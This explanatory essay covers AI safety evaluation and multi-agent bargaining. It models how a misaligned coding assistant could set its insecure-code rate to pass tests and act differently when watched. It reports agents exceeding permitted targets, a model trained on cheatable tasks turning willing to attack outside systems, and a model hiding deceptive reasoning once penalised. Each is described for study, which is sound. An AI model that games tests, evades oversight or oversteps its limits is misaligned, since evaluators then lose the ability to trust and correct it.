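If tests look like real use, a system must hold the same belief in both. Kovařík and colleagues model this as imperfect recall, meaning that a deployed copy of the system cannot remember whether its testing is over. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, then uses it 10,000 times only if it never produced insecure code in a test. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to produce insecure code.

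A naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant produces insecure code on a fixed share of tasks, such as 1%. But a strategic assistant can choose its rate d. If it cannot recognise tests and each task is independent, the expected number of insecure programs in use is

$$10{,}000\,d\,(1-d)^{1000}$$

This is highest when d is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The table assumes that the company detects all insecure code in tests and does not monitor later use.

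| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Insecure programs in use if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has a fixed 1% rate** | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| **Chooses its rate but cannot recognise tests** | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| **Recognises every test** | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

Making the tests unrecognisable therefore reduces the damage by a factor of 1,000, although an assistant that passes every test still has a 27% chance of being misaligned. Running 2,000 tests would not lower that chance, because the assistant would halve the rate at which it writes insecure programs and pass just as often. But the extra tests would halve the number of insecure programs. Game theory can help evaluators choose the number of tests, and they cannot choose sensibly if they assume that the assistant's rate is fixed.

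Keeping tests realistic is hard. Kovařík and colleagues compare it to the arms race between antivirus companies, which build decoy machines, and virus writers, who design viruses to avoid them. Misconduct can also start after testing ends. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them several months after a software update.

Realistic tests can also make real targets harder to recognise. Anthropic notes that security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not clearly show an AI system that it has left the exercise. In the first threshold model, the system behaves better in real use because it suspects a test. But a system that thinks tests permit attacks may become more dangerous, because it could mistake a real target for part of a test.

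### Telling systems the truth

After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside evaluators to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. It also recommended stating limits as instructions, for example by telling the model not to access the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access. Evaluators should also check that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for one outside the permitted area.

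Clear limits might have stopped Opus 4.7, which responded to evidence about permission, but they are not enough to stop agents that knowingly exceed them, as in the Hugging Face attack.

Telling a system honestly whether a task is real also conflicts with realistic testing, which depends on the system not knowing. If developers describe some tests as real, the system has less reason to believe them when they truthfully call a task real. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common, and the prompt for every real task includes a statement that it is real. If one in five test prompts includes the same statement, reading it should lower the system's estimate that it is being tested from 50% to 17%. If every test prompt includes it, the estimate should stay at 50%.

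### Conduct that does not depend on the belief

Developers could instead train a system to behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In the first threshold model, this means making misconduct itself reduce the system's payoff by more than 1. Anthropic found that adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, this model was willing to attack outside systems, and Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

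This training was also evaluated with tests, so the models may have behaved differently than they would in real use. Training against visible misconduct can also teach a system to hide it. According to Kovařík and colleagues, an OpenAI model penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs but continued the original behaviour.

Some conduct should depend on whether a target is real. A security exercise is useful only if the AI system is willing to attack simulated targets. In the second threshold model, a system with an H of 1,000 would refuse whenever it thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that its target was real, so evaluators could not measure what it can do. Training the system to attack only targets on an explicit list would avoid this problem, because the system would not have to decide whether they were real. The evaluator would then be responsible for ensuring that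 every listed target was safe to attack.

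## What if agents from different developers hold incompatible beliefs?

A developer can't choose which other agents its system will meet after release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an experiment with two driving agents built on GPT-3.5. The experimenters trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to pull over to the left, which they took to be the rule in India. Either rule clears a path if everyone follows it. The two agents blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The case study doesn't report results for a pair trained on the same rule, so the training itself may explain some of the failures.

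*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents whose goals partly differ, and collusion, which is unwanted cooperation. Incompatible beliefs can cause the first two. According to the report, better communication should prevent much miscoordination, but it is less likely to prevent bargaining failures, because even highly capable agents have a reason to hide what they know. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that safety tests of single agents cannot predict failures that arise from interaction.

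### Equilibria and priors chosen separately

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the release of an AI agent as a move in a game between developers. Each developer chooses how its agent learns and acts, and the results depend on the combination of these choices. Even if all developers want a fair outcome, their agents may follow different equilibria or start from different priors.

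Suppose agents A and B share a server that only one can use at a time. A turn is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. A's developer thinks equal turns are fair, which gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 0.5. B's developer thinks equal payoffs are fair, so A should get one turn in five and each should average 0.8. Both developers train their agents to punish anyone who takes more than a fair share. Either rule works if both agents follow it. But when A claims half the turns, B treats this as cheating and punishes A, and A may punish B in return.

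*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives a simpler example of incompatible policies. A seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while a buyer's agent leaves after two. They never reach a deal, even if the discounted price would suit both.

Clifton illustrates the problem of different priors with a threat. In a numerical version, one agent demands 20 from another and threatens to cause damage worth 100 if the target refuses. The target does not know whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, so it gives in only if it thinks the probability of commitment is above 20%. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener, which therefore commits only if it expects the target to give in.

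Suppose the target puts the probability at 10%, but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 50%. The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the damage follows. This could not happen if the developers had agreed on a single probability for both agents to use. At 10% the threatener would expect a refusal and make no threat, and at 50% the target would pay. Agreeing on a prior therefore prevents the damage but can still reward extortion.

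### Dividing 100

Mistaken beliefs can also prevent a deal when nobody makes a threat. Suppose two AI agents represent a claimant and a defendant in a dispute over 100. They can agree on a split or go to court, where the winner gets everything and each side pays costs of 10. An agent that thinks its side would win with probability p expects 100p − 10 from court, so it rejects any split that gives its side less.

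| Claimant's estimate of its own chance | Defendant's estimate of its own chance | Least each accepts | Claimant's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 and 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 30% | 60 and 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 30% | 30% | 20 and 20 | 20 to 80 |
| 70% | 70% | 60 and 60 | None |

For a prize V, estimates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, no split is acceptable to both agents if

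$$(p_1+p_2-1)\,V>c_1+c_2$$

In the last row, the two sides' estimates add up to 140%. The extra 40 percentage points are worth 40, more than the total cost of 20. If the claimant's true chance of winning is 50%, each side gets 40 on average from going to court, compared with 50 from an equal split.

Mistaken beliefs do not always prevent a deal. In the third row, the two agents disagree about who would win, but each is pessimistic about its own chances, so they have more possible settlements than two agents with accurate beliefs.

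Testing agents only against copies of themselves can miss incompatible beliefs. Suppose one developer's agents think claimants win 70% of lawsuits of a certain type, while another developer's agents think defendants win 70%. A settlement is always possible between two agents from the same developer, because their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 100%. But if the first developer's agent represents the claimant and the second's represents the defendant, each estimates its chance of winning at 70%, and no settlement is possible. If they switch sides, each estimates 30%, and they can settle easily. Even a test that pairs the two developers' agents will miss the problem if it tries only this second arrangement.

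### Does talking remove the disagreement?

Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two agents with a common prior cannot both give their own side a 70% chance of winning if these estimates are common knowledge. The claimant's agent gives its side a 70% chance in every situation compatible with what is common knowledge, whatever its private evidence. The claimant's chance under the common prior, averaged over these situations, must therefore also be 70%. The same argument for the defendant's agent puts the claimant's chance at 30%, which is a contradiction.

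Suppose both agents start out giving each side a 50% chance of winning, and each then finds independent evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if its own side would win. Each now gives its own side a 70% chance. If they share their evidence, the two pieces cancel out, both return to 50%, and they can settle. Honestly stating their estimates is enough if each knows that the other started at 50%, because each can then work out how strong the other's evidence is.

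Without a common prior, this argument fails. If the estimates of 70% come from different training and not from private evidence, neither agent has a reason to revise its estimate when it hears the other's. The agents can therefore still go to court even if they understand each other perfectly.

The agents may also not know each other's real opinions. An agent that estimates 50% would accept 40, but it could claim to estimate 60% and hold out for more. Each agent therefore has reason to doubt what the other says. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes a similar point about Chicken, where each driver can claim to expect the other to yield, whatever she really believes.

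New evidence that both agents see can help even without a common prior. Suppose each agent's prior is equivalent to having seen ten similar cases, seven of them won by its own side. Both then see n new cases, split evenly between the two sides. Each estimates its own chance as

$$\frac{7+n/2}{10+n}$$

After ten new cases, both estimates are 60% and both agents would accept an equal split. The new cases narrow the disagreement because the agents agree on how much each one counts. If each agent dismissed its own side's defeats as exceptions, more cases might not bring them any closer.

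Language models can become more optimistic as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between different models and privately asked each model how likely it was to win. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. If both agents in the court example held these estimates, the excess would rise from 46 to 67, far above the total cost of 20. In debates between copies of the same model that were told they had exactly a 50% chance, the average rose from 50% to 57.1%, which would give an excess of 14 and still leave room for a settlement. However, the models were debating rather than bargaining, and all dated from early 2025 or before.

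Talking is more useful when agents need to coordinate their plans. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models buy resources from a shared pool for private projects. If they tried to buy more than the pool contained, both got nothing. When their interests conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the maximum. Some pairs still stuck to early proposals, split resources equally when another plan would have earned more, or lost track of what they had agreed. The remaining gap was not due to a lack of reasoning ability, since each model could find the best allocation alone if it had all the information.

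### Agreements, disclosure and mediators

Clifton suggests that developers could build a single agent together, choose compatible learning methods, or at least agree on procedures for high-stakes encounters. They could also agree on how to derive a shared estimate from data that both sides can see. This is safer than averaging the agents' stated estimates, which would encourage both to exaggerate.

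For legal disputes, the developers could agree on one forecasting model trained on public judgments. If it gave the claimant a 55% chance of winning, the claimant would accept 45 or more and the defendant 35 or more, so the claimant's share could be from 45 to 65. The agents would still need a rule for choosing within that range, such as taking the midpoint. The developers would also have to agree before release and trust each other to follow the agreement. Such coordination is not always desirable, since sellers with correlated pricing algorithms can end up charging customers more.

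If the disagreement comes from private information, verifiable disclosure may resolve it. Suppose a claimant's documents imply a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of winning, all equally likely. A claimant at 70% will show them. The defendant then infers that a claimant who shows nothing has a 40% chance on average, so a claimant at 50% will show hers too. Only claimants at 30% stay silent, and the defendant can infer their chance from their silence. This requires the defendant to know that the documents exist and to agree on what they imply, so it would not help two agents that draw different conclusions from the same documents.

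A mediator could collect private information from both sides and propose a split without passing the information on. But if both agents sincerely insist on at least 60, no split of 100 will satisfy them. The mediator would have to change their estimates or contribute 20 of its own. Even with a common prior, private information can prevent good deals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 result that efficient trade cannot be guaranteed when the buyer and seller each know only their own value for the good.

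### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can sometimes make a conflict cheaper without agreeing on who would win. Suppose both sides believe a private arbitrator would decide the dispute exactly as the court would, but the arbitrator charges each side 1 instead of 10. An agent that estimates a 70% chance of winning 100 expects 69 from arbitration and 60 from court. Both sides prefer arbitration, whatever their estimates.

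This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. Such a change makes no player worse off, however they would have played without it, and sometimes makes at least one player better off. The players do not need to agree on what would otherwise happen.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such improvements by having players choose tokens and commit in advance to the outcome of each combination. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. She would never concede on her own, because swerving is always better for her.

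| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff with tokens is halfway between the original payoff and 5. This keeps the players' incentives the same, so they should choose tokens just as they would have chosen actions. For example, if only the first player picks the "dare" token, the second player concedes and the first pays her 3, which turns payoffs of 8 and 0 into 5 and 3.

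If there is no such extra option, the players may still be able to sell the payoff they would otherwise waste. Suppose their total payoff is −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. They commit to an outcome with a total of 6 even if both choose "dare" tokens, but promise the 24 they save in that case to an outside buyer. The buyer pays for this promise in advance, and the players share the price. If the buyer thinks that each player will independently dare with probability 1/6, the promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players' incentives stay the same because they receive the price whatever tokens they choose.

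All of this requires binding commitments and a way to make payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that can be verified after the event. Players must also treat two games with the same incentives in the same way, but language models sometimes change their choices when only the order of the options changes.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's code and may have wrong beliefs about which program the other will use. In its example, two assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its user's favourite slot because it expects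 the other to give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, although they drop the confirmation condition.

A renegotiating program first computes the outcome without renegotiation. If that outcome is inefficient and the other program accepts the same improvement, both switch to it. Here they could switch to slot 3. If the other program does not accept, the first acts as it would have without renegotiation. An agent therefore loses nothing by using such a program, provided others don't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

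The agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to accept enough improvements to guarantee both agents at least their lowest payoffs among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that lowest payoff is 1 for each agent.

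In the court example, the guaranteed payoff is 0, because every split of the 100 is efficient, including those that give one side nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the agents know the payoffs and are unsure only about each other's programs, whereas the two agents in court disagree about the payoffs.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated two-player games, allowing payments made token-based improvements much more common. It also generally made it harder to bargain over which improvement to adopt, because players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other.

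### Will beliefs align without intervention?

Developers may not need these remedies if experience, competition or shared training data makes their agents' beliefs compatible. In the earlier example, ten shared cases were enough to make a settlement possible. But disputes that settle produce no new judgments, and agents may face a severe conflict only once. Clifton also points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that the available evidence may fit several models of another agent. For example, if everyone gives in to an agent's threats, nobody learns whether it was bluffing.

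Competition could eliminate agents whose mistakes cost their users money, but it can also reward optimism. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning in court, and agents settle at the midpoint of the possible range when they can. The table gives an agent's average payoff.

| | Opponent estimates 50% | Opponent estimates 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent estimates 50%** | 50 | 40 |
| **Agent estimates 70%** | 60 | 40 |

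An overconfident agent never does worse than an accurate one, and it does better against an accurate opponent. A developer therefore gains nothing by correcting only its own agent's beliefs, although both developers would gain if they both did so. If the overconfident estimate were 65%, an accurate agent would get 42.5 against an overconfident opponent, while an overconfident agent would get 40, so competition could preserve a mixture of accurate and overconfident agents.

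The evidence on whether models from different developers coordinate worse than copies of the same model is mixed. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of three models in a simulated world where teammates share rewards. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than their members did when each played with copies of itself, by 3.3 percentage points on average. One of these teams combined three sizes of Google's Gemma model, so models from the same developer can also coordinate worse than copies.

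Yao and colleagues found that when interests conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did better together than with copies of themselves, achieving 79.8% of the maximum joint reward compared with 63.7% and 68.2%. When interests conflicted less, GPT-5 mini did worse with Qwen 3.5 Flash (77.4%) than with a copy of itself (85.6%). These scores don't measure whether the models' beliefs were compatible.

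Shared training can also give agents the same tendency to overestimate their own chances. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate identical copies and told them only that their opponents were equally capable, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate. At either level of confidence, two agents could not settle the dispute over 100.
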